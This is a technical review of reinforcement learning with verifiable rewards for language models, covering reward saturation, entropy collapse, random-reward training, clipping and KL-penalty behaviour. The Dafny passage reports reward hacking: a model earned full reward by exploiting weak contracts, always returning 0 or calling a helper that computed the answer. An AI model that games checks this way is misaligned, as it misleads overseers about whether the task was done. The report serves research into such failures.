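One-example training helps several models, but continued improvement long after training accuracy reached its ceiling is well documented only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the sail problem raised its average score from 17.5% to only 19.0%, and scores in almost all the Llama runs began to fall before step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's long solutions, improved from 37.4% to 44.3% but began to decline after about 100 steps. It improved for longer when trained on four or 16 problems.

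The Qwen maths models also had an unusual amount of formatting to fix. Only about 2% of the Llama model's answers ended in repetition, compared with 20% for the 7B Qwen model and 40% for the 1.5B one. The large early gains are therefore a poor guide to what other models would do.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) tried one-example training on logic puzzles with Qwen and Llama models. Models that could sometimes solve the chosen puzzle reached high accuracy on it within a few dozen steps and kept getting better at other puzzles of the same type. They improved little on other types. Wang and colleagues had found wider transfer. Training on the circle problem raised the 1.5B model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 30.2% to 33.4%. This difference may arise because repaired formatting helps on every maths benchmark, whereas different types of logic puzzle have less in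 common.

### Runs that continued past a plateau

Other studies have continued reinforcement learning after scores levelled off, or have trained long enough for that to happen. The table groups these runs with the ones above by what happened to held-out scores (those on problems outside the training set).

| Run | Training reward | Later stretch | Held-out score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sail problem | near its maximum | steps 100 to 1,540 | 31.6% → 35.0% | gain |
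| Circle problem | near its maximum | steps 500 to 2,000 | 25.8% → 35.7% | gain |
| Hard problems after mid-training | well below its maximum at the start | hundreds of steps | still rising | gain |
| Sail problem without entropy bonus | near its maximum | after step 150 | little change | nothing |
| MATH, 20 epochs | 68.7% → 77.1% | after epoch 5 | about 72% | nothing |
| Prolonged training, 16 rollouts per prompt | solved problems filtered out | after step 3,000 | 61.69% → 62.08% → 62.02% | nothing |
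| Programs in Dafny | 0.595 → 0.752 out of 1 | steps 430 to 500 | 0.581 → 0.539 | slight decline |
| Prolonged training, first run extended | not known to be at its maximum | extended with the same settings | sharp drop on Codeforces | steep decline |
| Entropy bonus alone | never saturated | after step 20 | 63.4% → 0% | collapse |

Only the one-problem runs with a reward term and the runs by Yang and colleagues on already solved MATH problems were at the maximum reward, and the latter started there. The other runs are weak evidence about reward saturation because they had either a flat test score or a training reward that could still rise substantially.

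The 20-epoch run comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH. After the fifth epoch, the success rate on training problems kept climbing while the validation score stayed near 72%. The paper observes that updates increasingly came from problems the model had nearly solved. In the sail run, by contrast, the test score rose while training accuracy was already at its ceiling.

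### Verified programs in Dafny

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), the training reward also rose while held-out performance stopped improving. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote programs in Dafny, a language in which the programmer writes a contract, a formal statement of what the code must do, and software tries to prove that the code fulfils it. A program earned 1 if the proof succeeded and the contract was intact, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Training used 618 problems and no KL penalty, with another 265 problems for validation.

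The validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at step 430, then fell to 0.539 by step 500. Tan interprets the fall as a sign of overfitting, because the training reward rose from 0.595 to 0.752 over the same steps. But the fall amounts to about 11 of the 265 problems, roughly what chance alone could produce. The 0.581 peak was also the highest of some 100 validation checks, and the highest of many noisy measurements usually overstates the true level. There is therefore better evidence that the model stopped improving than that it got worse.

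More seriously, a program could sometimes earn full reward without solving the task. Tan examined five validation problems closely. One contract required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 earned full reward. Another contract contained a helper function that computed the required answer, and the model's program called it. Tan later filtered out weak contracts and let the model revise its programs after reading the verifier's error messages. With these changes, training raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

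### Late gains on hard problems

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied models that still had much to learn. They first mid-trained each model on about 27 billion tokens of selected text, including maths, code and science. For reinforcement learning, they chose maths problems that one of the mid-trained models had solved exactly once in 16 attempts. That model's average success rate on these problems was probably around 6%, about as far from reward saturation as a model can be while still getting a regular signal.

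Many held-out scores were still rising after hundreds of steps, including the coding scores of the 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3 and the MATH500 score of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small. Both models also improved on AIME 2026, a competition published after training had ended, so they can't have memorized its answers. The weights changed mostly in the first 200 to 400 steps, so useful improvement continued after the largest changes were over.

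In the same study, Runwal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, without mid-training, and the models' AIME scores stayed near zero throughout.

### Prolonged training and its restarts

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is a recipe for running reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey with later additions, ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps, when the KL penalty pulling the model towards the original outweighs the reward signal. To address this, ProRL periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained model and resets the optimizer's state.

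In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending the first run without such a reset and with unchanged settings caused a sharp drop on Codeforces, a competitive programming benchmark. In other cases, progress levelled off while the KL divergence from the reference policy suddenly jumped. Resetting the reference policy and the optimizer together restored stable training. Because the reset changed both at once, the result doesn't show which one had caused the problems.

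Even with resets, ProRL eventually levelled off. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had completed 3,000 steps of ProRL. Further training with 16 rollouts per prompt moved its maths average from 61.69% to 62.08% and then 62.02%. With 512 rollouts per prompt, it reached 62.85%. This is less than a point higher than with 16 rollouts, but it suggests that the plateau came partly from the training method rather than the model's limits.

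Both versions use dynamic sampling, which discards groups with equal rewards. With 16 rollouts per group, a problem that the model solves 99% of the time produces a usable group on 15% of visits, and a problem that it solves 0.1% of the time produces one on 1.6%. With 512 rollouts, the figures are 99% and 40%. Larger groups therefore let the model train more often on both nearly solved and nearly impossible problems, and the experiment can't show which kind made the difference.

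Liu and colleagues emphasize that larger groups also miss fewer correct answers. This matters because probabilities must add up to 1, so making the correct answers in a group more likely can make the missing ones less likely. A correct answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 but only 0.6% of groups of 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, very large groups stopped correct tokens from losing probability.

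A plateau can occur even without sampling noise. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the gradient can be almost zero even when a better policy exists. The paper constructs a case in which a basic policy-gradient method with a fixed reference, even with exact gradients, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/√ε to come within ε of the best result. A method that resets the reference needs only about 1/ε³ steps. If all constants are set to 1, the fixed-reference method still needs fewer steps at ε = 0.01, about 22,000 compared with a million. At ε = 0.0001, it needs about 10^43 steps, compared with 10^12 for the resetting method.

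## Entropy collapse and training on random rewards

Larger groups help only while the policy still produces different answers, and without countermeasures its answers usually become less and less varied. Policy entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are, often falls close to zero early in reinforcement learning. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

### Why rewarding likely answers lowers entropy

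In the two-answer model, raising the logit z by a small amount changes the entropy by −z × p(1 − p) times that amount. If the right answer has probability p = 0.9, z is 2.2 and entropy falls at a rate of 0.2. If p = 0.1, z is −2.2 and entropy rises at the same rate. So when the policy learns an answer it usually got wrong, entropy rises at first, peaks when the two answers are equally likely, and then falls as the policy approaches full reward.

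Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a rule for any number of answers. In one training step,

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(ln π, A),

where η is the learning rate, π is an answer's probability and A is its advantage. The covariance is positive when likely answers tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones. At p = 0.9, the right answer 102 has ln π = −0.11 and A = 0.1, while 112 has ln π = −2.30 and A = −0.9. The average advantage is zero, so the covariance is

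0.9 × (−0.11) × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−2.30) × (−0.9) ≈ 0.20,

which matches the rate above. This version of the rule assumes that every answer has its own logit and that the logit moves in proportion to the advantage. For the ordinary policy gradient, π × A takes the place of A.

When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, both large at first and small later. The covariance was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones. In the two-answer model, the covariance peaks at an accuracy of about 82% and shrinks to 0.05 at 99%, so a problem lowers entropy most when the model has mostly but not fully learned it.

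### The entropy-reward law

Cui and colleagues also compared entropy with test scores in runs on 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding tasks. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty and discarded groups with equal rewards. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. A curve with two fitted constants, a and b, described the relationship:

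R = −a × e^H + b,

where R is the test score and H is the entropy. As H approaches zero, R approaches a ceiling of b − a. Suppose a = 10 and b = 50 (invented numbers). The score is then 33.5 at an entropy of 0.5 and 38.9 at 0.1, and it can never exceed 40. A policy that has reached an entropy of 0.1 has almost nothing left to gain.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models and used it to forecast the next 200 steps. The typical error in the final score was 0.5 points for maths and 1.9 for coding.

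A good fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain, because both change steadily during training. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. The model finished with an entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.018 under plain GRPO, yet its average over five maths benchmarks was slightly higher, at 45.4% against 45.0%. A model can therefore become more accurate without losing entropy. Cui and colleagues limit their law to runs without such interventions, and they say it may not hold for all of those.

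Jin and colleagues also found that the covariance was a poor predictor of how entropy changed from one step to the next. In five training set-ups, its rank correlation with the measured change was generally small. They suspect the optimizer is the cause, since the theory assumes plain gradient descent and the runs used AdamW, but they didn't repeat the measurement with plain gradient descent. The covariance could still follow the overall decline in entropy, as Cui and colleagues observed, without predicting the fluctuations between steps.

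Jin and colleagues trace the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on these tokens, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with negative advantages. A long wrong answer consists mostly of tokens that the model considered likely, so penalizing it moves probability to the alternatives. This differs from the two-answer model, where the wrong answer is rare and penalizing it lowers entropy.

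### How collapse and saturation feed each other

If a collapsed policy produces the same solution eight times, all eight answers earn the same reward, so the group has zero reward variance and adds no reward term to the update. Unless another part of the update makes the policy's outputs more varied, the next group will probably look the same. The policy gets stuck whether the repeated solution is right or wrong.

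Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, studied models that had lost entropy before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked solutions to programming problems for between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps. The table shows averages over three seeds.

| Epochs of supervised training | Entropy before RL | One-attempt success before RL | Peak ten-attempt success during RL |
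|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The version with the best one-attempt score before reinforcement learning was the worst starting point for it. In one run, that version's one-attempt success rate, p, fell from 18.7% to 2.0% by step 200. For groups of eight attempts, Aphale and Liu calculate that the share of groups without a gradient, (1 − p)^8 + p^8, rose from about 19% to 85%. They computed these shares from average success on 40 test problems and did not count groups during training. Nearly all such groups would contain only wrong answers, so this is a collapse toward zero success, not reward saturation. The formula is symmetric, so a model with 98% accuracy would also get no gradient from 85% of its groups. More than half of all groups give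 no gradient when p is below 8.3% or above 91.7%.

Missing gradients can explain why a policy fails to recover, but not why its success rate fell. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum and weight decay caused the fall, but this seems unlikely because momentum fades within tens of steps and weight decay is usually tiny. The policy was also still changing, since its ten-attempt success rose from 17.6% at step 200 to 33.1% at step 400. The gap between the versions with one and 5.8 epochs of supervised training also shrank in a more thorough evaluation after training, where they scored 59.7% and 55.3% respectively.

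Restoring entropy didn't help. Aphale and Liu applied label smoothing to the 5.8-epoch version, which raised its one-attempt success before reinforcement learning to 60%. At that accuracy, fewer than 2% of groups of eight would lack a gradient, yet ten-attempt success during GRPO peaked at only 21.4%, so the failure must have had a cause other than missing gradients. Label smoothing spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, including useless tokens, so the extra entropy may have produced little worth exploring. A KL penalty also made results worse. Both tests used a single seed.

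A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with a one-attempt success rate of 35% to 41%. At those rates, the formula predicts that at most 3.2% of groups lack a gradient. All four versions of the model improved, by 0.3 to 2.4 points. This fits the explanation, although the model was also larger and from a different family.

### Rewards decided by a coin flip

Training on random rewards shows what an update does when the reward carries no information. A coin flip decides whether each answer earns 1 or 0, so the advantages don't depend on the quality of the answers. Without clipping, the reward's average push on every logit is zero.

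Training on random rewards can still change a model a great deal. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, and its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they used correct rewards. The share of answers in which the model reasoned in computer code also rose from 65% to over 90%, although it couldn't run the code. Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from the same training.

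Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a safeguard that GRPO inherited from PPO. The software usually makes several updates on one batch of answers. For each token it computes the ratio r between the token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. The objective for a token with advantage A is

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where the clip function replaces values outside the limits with the nearest limit. At the first update, r is exactly 1 and clipping does nothing. Later, it blocks any push that would move a token further past a limit, but lets through pushes in the opposite direction.

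| | r below 0.8 | r between 0.8 and 1.2 | r above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | up | up | blocked |
| Negative advantage | blocked | down | down |
| Average over coin flips | up | zero | down |

So even with random rewards, tokens outside the limits feel a systematic push back towards their old probability.

Most of the tokens that reach a clipping limit are rare. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, and its logit must fall by 1.25 to reach the lower limit. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit when its logit rises by 0.18 and the lower limit when its logit falls by 0.23. The upper clip therefore lowers entropy, mainly by stopping rare tokens from becoming more common, and the lower clip raises it, mainly by stopping them from becoming rarer.

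Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derived this effect for simplified versions of the algorithm. With random rewards, one version gives an entropy change proportional to

P_low × (S_low − H) − P_up × (S_up − H).

P_low and P_up are the probabilities that a token lies beyond the lower or upper limit, and S_low and S_up are the average values of −ln π for those tokens. A token with a probability of 1% has −ln π = 4.6, far above a typical entropy of 0.3, so both brackets are positive and the two clips change entropy in opposite directions. This depends on language models giving most of the probability to a few tokens. If all tokens were equally likely, −ln π would equal H and both terms would be zero.

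With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, rare tokens reach the upper limit slightly sooner, so entropy probably falls overall. Jin and colleagues varied the limits while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and four updates per batch. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Limits on r | Final entropy | One attempt | At least one of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
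| 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Entropy always changes in the direction Park and colleagues predict. But clipping isn't the only cause of collapse, because entropy also fell to 0.118 with one update per batch, when r is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

### The dispute over what clipping explains

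According to Shao and colleagues, clipping favours habits from pretraining. A token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4% before the clip blocks it, while one at 85% can rise to 100%. If reasoning in code is already common and tends to work well for a model, making it more common raises the score.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without clipping. Runs without clipping often improved on MATH500, while those with clipping sometimes got worse. This is good evidence that the gains don't require clipping.

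Their other argument, that the correction from clipping is too small to matter, is weaker. They found that the upper clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the ordinary reward term was at least 17 times the size of the correction. But under random rewards, the ordinary term averages out to zero. If the correction always pointed the same way, its total would grow in proportion to the number of steps n, while the total of the ordinary term would grow only as √n. A correction 1/17 the size of the ordinary term would match it in total after 17² = 289 steps.

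The two later studies agree that the upper clip lowers entropy but disagree about whether lower entropy explains the gains. Park and colleagues say that lower entropy consistently drives random-reward training across many model families. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, entropy rose in the runs without clipping even as scores improved.

The curvature of the entropy function explains how unbiased noise can raise entropy. Suppose a random update moves z up or down by 1 with equal probability. From p = 0.5, either move lowers entropy from 0.69 to 0.58. From p = 0.9, one move lowers it to 0.17 and the other raises it to 0.54, so the average rises from 0.33 to 0.35. Chen and colleagues proved a general version for small steps. With two answers, noise lowers entropy when p is between 17.6% and 82.4% and raises it when the policy is more one-sided. Park and colleagues omit this effect from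 their formula because they keep only terms proportional to the learning rate, and this effect grows with its square.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the model. If n of the G answers in a group are right, random rewards reduce the total advantage of those answers by n(G − n)/G on average, compared with correct rewards. In a group of 16, that is 4 when half the answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are. Random rewards should therefore disrupt strong models less. But correct rewards would have given the right answers a total advantage of exactly n(G − n)/G, so random rewards leave them with zero on average. The calculation explains why strong models train more steadily, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

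Chen and colleagues' experiments show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen's maths models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on solutions from a stronger model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained little. When they switched to harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving too.

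Memorized test problems could also account for part of the gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains, and the random-reward gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025. Chen and colleagues reply that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't improve, even though it may have memorized test problems too. This suggests that memorization alone isn't enough to produce the gain, but it may still be necessary. They also acknowledge signs of memorization in the models behind R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

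The size of the gain depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no further training. They quote an earlier summary of *Spurious Rewards* in which rewarding only the format of the answer added 16.4 points, so a large part of the random-reward gain may also come from answers that the grading software can read. *Checking the Checkers* considers the cause unresolved because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

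### Keeping entropy from collapsing

The simplest remedy is the asymmetric clipping that *DAPO* introduced, which raises the upper limit to 1.28. In tests by Jin and colleagues, it increased final entropy thirtyfold, but it has no target level, so entropy can drift.

An entropy bonus acts more directly, but its coefficient is hard to set. If it is too small, the bonus has no effect, and if it is too large, entropy climbs rapidly. The adaptive version by He and colleagues raises the coefficient step by step while entropy is below a threshold and lowers it otherwise. Cui and colleagues found simple entropy bonuses ineffective, but a small fixed bonus helped when Wang and colleagues trained on a single problem.

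Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a small random selection of them, while KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to the tokens with the largest values. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation of the training library verl, KL-Cov raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8% to 52.2%, compared with 47.2% for asymmetric clipping. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only 2.0 points on average.

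Jin and colleagues found that neither Clip-Cov nor KL-Cov improved one-attempt accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Clip-Cov averaged 45.0%, the same as plain GRPO, and KL-Cov averaged 43.5%. Removing the gradient from randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages gave 44.9%, so selecting tokens by covariance made little difference to this score. Clip-Cov did better when the model had 64 attempts, scoring 75.8%, compared with 73.1% for random selection and 71.3% for plain GRPO.

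Jin and colleagues compared 19 variants of GRPO on this model, using the full training set. Final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88, but one-attempt accuracy varied only from 42.2% to 45.7%. The 64-attempt scores varied more, from 67.7% to 75.8%. At least on this model, entropy control has more effect on how many problems the model can solve given many attempts than on how reliably it solves them in one.

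Rewarding uncertain tokens doesn't necessarily preserve entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) increases the advantage of tokens where the policy was uncertain, and reports that answers kept getting longer past 1,000 steps, which did not happen with a plain entropy bonus. But the policy gradually becomes confident at those tokens. When Jin and colleagues tried the method, entropy fell to 0.017, slightly lower than under plain GRPO, while one-attempt accuracy rose to 45.5%.

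Other methods steer entropy towards a target throughout training. *EntroPIC* (2025) adjusts the weight of high-probability samples according to the current gap between entropy and its target and the gap accumulated so far. It helps little where training is already stable. Entrocraft, the method in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026), lowers the target over time, because holding entropy too high made long runs unstable. On Qwen3-14B-Base, it raised average accuracy on three maths benchmarks from 54.1% to 55.3%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 76.6% to 81.5%. Most of the second gain comes from AIME 2025, where the share rose from 40.0% to 53.3%, a difference of four problems.

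### When entropy erupts

According to *EPO* (2025), entropy is more likely to become uncontrolled than to collapse when agents are trained to act over many turns. An agent may search, click or issue commands more than 30 times before it receives a reward. The same weights control every turn, so according to the paper, an update that changes behaviour on one turn also changes entropy on all the others.

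*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) trained Llama3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on simulated household tasks, online shopping and web search. In all three, entropy rose sharply after the reward levelled off. The effect was strongest in the shopping task, where the Llama model's reward dropped abruptly after the spike. The noise effect that Chen and colleagues describe could contribute to the rise in entropy. Once the reward levels off, differences in reward may come mostly from chance, and random updates raise the entropy of a policy that is already nearly deterministic. No experiment has tested this explanation for agents.

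Long agent runs can also collapse. In *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained agents to research questions using text and images, entropy dropped sharply while the reward was still well below what the agents later achieved. The collapsed agents kept producing long transcripts and using their tools, but repeated nearly identical searches. The developers watched for the drop, restored the weights and optimizer state from an earlier checkpoint, and resumed training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate until the reward reached a new plateau. They did not use a constant entropy bonus from the start because it could have interfered with early learning, when the agents already explored enough.

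## The KL penalty when the task reward no longer distinguishes answers

When all answers earn the same reward, the KL penalty still favours some over others, because it pulls the policy towards the reference policy's distribution over answers. An entropy bonus is less selective and favours variety of any kind, including gibberish.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

With the penalty, training maximizes the expected reward minus β × KL(π‖π_ref), where the KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y from the policy π. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. Adding probability to answer y changes the total at a rate of

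r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β,

so this rate must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives the formula from which the derivation of DPO starts:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the formula has older roots in control theory, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

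When a checker returns 0 or 1, the best policy under the KL penalty has e^(1/β) times the reference's odds of success, so its logit z is higher by 1/β. If the reference is right half the time, the best policy is right 73% of the time at β = 1 and fails once in 22,000 attempts at β = 0.1. The penalty therefore gives the logit a finite target, whereas the expected reward alone keeps rising with the logit. But at the common setting of β = 0.001, the target is one failure in about 10^434 attempts, which no training run could reach.

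Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates the β that gives a target accuracy of 90%. β is 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the reference model is already at 90%, β must be infinite. A training run normally uses one β for all its problems, so the target accuracy under the penalty varies from problem to problem.

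The best policy produces right answers in the same proportions as the reference. Suppose the reference outputs "102" 45% of the time, "The answer is 102" 15% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The best policy then gives the two right answers in a ratio of 3 to 1 at any β. If training has shifted the ratio to 1 to 9, the reward doesn't correct it, but the penalty pushes it back toward 3 to 1. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the right ones scaled up, here to 75% and 25%.

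A small β does little to preserve this variety. If the reference is right half the time, a policy can reach perfect accuracy with a KL divergence of only 0.69. A policy that always writes one particular long, correct solution, to which the reference gives a probability of 10^(−20), has a KL divergence of 46. But at β = 0.001 the penalty is just 0.046, so this policy still scores higher than a varied policy that is right 95% of the time.

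Dymetman argues that a network unable to represent the filtered model will drift towards a few safe answers as β shrinks. He tested this with a tiny model that generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is right if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the one before, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one sequence.

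Accuracy and variety conflict in this example, since the model of this kind with the lowest KL divergence from the filtered model was right only 39% of the time. But Dymetman also saw collapse at small β in a model that could represent the filtered model exactly, because the reward gradient was very steep early in training.

### From a solved problem back to mistakes

In the two-answer model, the average push from the reward is p(1 − p) and the average push from the penalty is −β(z − z_ref)p(1 − p). The penalty therefore cancels a fraction β(z − z_ref) of the reward's push. This fraction is less than 1% when β = 0.001, the reference is at 50% and the policy is at 99.99%. This fits the ablation on the sail problem, where the KL penalty had no detectable effect.

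In a group without a mistake, only the penalty acts, and it lowers z slightly. Mistakes gradually become more likely until one appears and the reward term raises z again. The policy settles where, on average, the many small decreases in z balance the occasional large increases.

The pull toward the reference is especially weak in groups without mistakes if the software estimates the KL divergence from sampled answers. If the policy answers correctly with probability 0.99 and the reference with probability 0.6, the average pull is 0.041β, but a group of right answers supplies only 0.005β. Most of the average pull comes from sampled mistakes, because they are 40 times rarer under the policy than under the reference. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an estimator that uses the whole distribution over next tokens instead of just the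 sampled token. In this one-token example, it would give the full pull in every group.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation s changes where the policy settles. Without it, the reward and penalty balance when

p(1 − p) = β(z − z_ref)p(1 − p),

which gives z − z_ref = 1/β, the same as the formula for the best policy. (Using the group mean as the baseline lowers this slightly, to (1 − 1/G)/β.) With the division, the reward's average push near the ceiling is about (1 − p)√(G − 1), while the penalty's is about β(z − z_ref)(1 − p). They balance at

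z − z_ref ≈ √(G − 1)/β.

For groups of eight, the policy therefore moves about 2.6 times as far from the reference on the logit scale. The table assumes the reference is right half the time. The first row is a sum over all possible groups, because the approximation is poor when mistakes are common.

| β | Failure rate of the best policy | Failure rate where GRPO settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 8.6% |
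| 0.5 | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 3 × 10^(−10)% |

Larger groups weaken the penalty further. Increasing the group size from eight answers to 64 has the same effect on the balance point as dividing β by three.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved a related result for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. Over repeated rounds of training, the success rate converges to a fixed point that depends on β and the reference's success rate. This fixed point is always higher than the reference's success rate. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the policies GRPO settles on don't follow the e^(r/β) formula.

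### Training on 190 problems without a reward signal

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 190 MATH problems that the model had solved in all 512 attempts or in none. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the update. The paper compared this run with GRPO on ordinary MATH problems, using groups of eight and β = 0.001, and tracked KL divergence, average advantage and accuracy. It concludes that problems without a reward signal mainly keep the policy close to the reference instead of improving it.

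But if a policy starts at the reference, the penalty's gradient is zero there. If every advantage is also zero, neither term changes the weights. To observe the penalty pulling a policy back toward its reference, one would have to train the model away from the reference first and then switch to problems it already solves.

Mixing the two kinds of problem also makes the accuracy hard to interpret. Accuracy can only fall on problems the model always solves and only rise on those it never solves, so the changes could cancel out. The average advantage isn't very informative either, because GRPO's advantages add up to zero in every group. Any nonzero average must come from how the software weights answers, for example by length. The absolute size of the advantages would be more informative.

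The reward may still distinguish between answers to a problem that the model has answered correctly 512 times. A problem with a 0.1% failure rate has a 60% chance of passing that filter. A batch of 128 such problems, with eight answers each, would contain about one mistake per step.

The same study trained the model on problems it usually solved, leaving out those whose answers all received the same reward. This raised its average on five maths benchmarks from 30.9% to 33.6%, while training on the full set raised it to 37.6%. Problems that a model usually solves can therefore still improve it through its occasional mistakes.

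### Errors in the gradient of the penalty

All of this assumes the software computes the penalty's gradient correctly, which it often doesn't. The software estimates the KL divergence from sampled answers because it can't sum over every possible one. The simplest estimator, K1, is ln(π/π_ref) for each sampled answer. K3 adds π_ref/π − 1, which averages to zero and usually makes the estimate less noisy.

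The software can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that differentiating the estimate generally gives the wrong gradient, even when the estimate is right on average. Differentiation misses how changing the policy also changes which answers the software samples.

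Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with four combinations of estimator and placement. The table lists their results next to the average push on z in the two-answer model, with the reference at 0.6. A negative push is towards the reference.

| Method | Push at p = 0.9 | Push at p = 0.999 | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
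| K1 in the reward (correct gradient) | −0.16β | −0.0065β | stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in the loss (usual in GRPO) | −0.30β | −0.40β | stable |
| K3 in the reward | +0.14β | +0.39β | partial or complete collapse |

K1 in the loss adds noise but doesn't move the policy on average. In this example, K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from its reference, because K3 is largest for answers that the policy has made much rarer, and subtracting it from the reward makes those answers rarer still. Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and high variance caused the collapse, and the calculation gives one way the bias could do so.

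K3 in the loss follows the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of the usual KL(π‖π_ref). Its average pull is β(p − p_ref), which doesn't fade as p approaches 1. Tang and Munos show that the best policy then gives each answer a probability of βπ_ref/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a small β, the failure rate is roughly β times the reference's failure rate. With a reference at 50% and β = 0.1, the policy fails 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.0045% under the usual KL. At β = 0.001 it fails about once in 2,000 attempts, or once in 5,300 if GRPO divides by s. A long run could reach either rate, but not the usual KL's target of one failure in 10^434.

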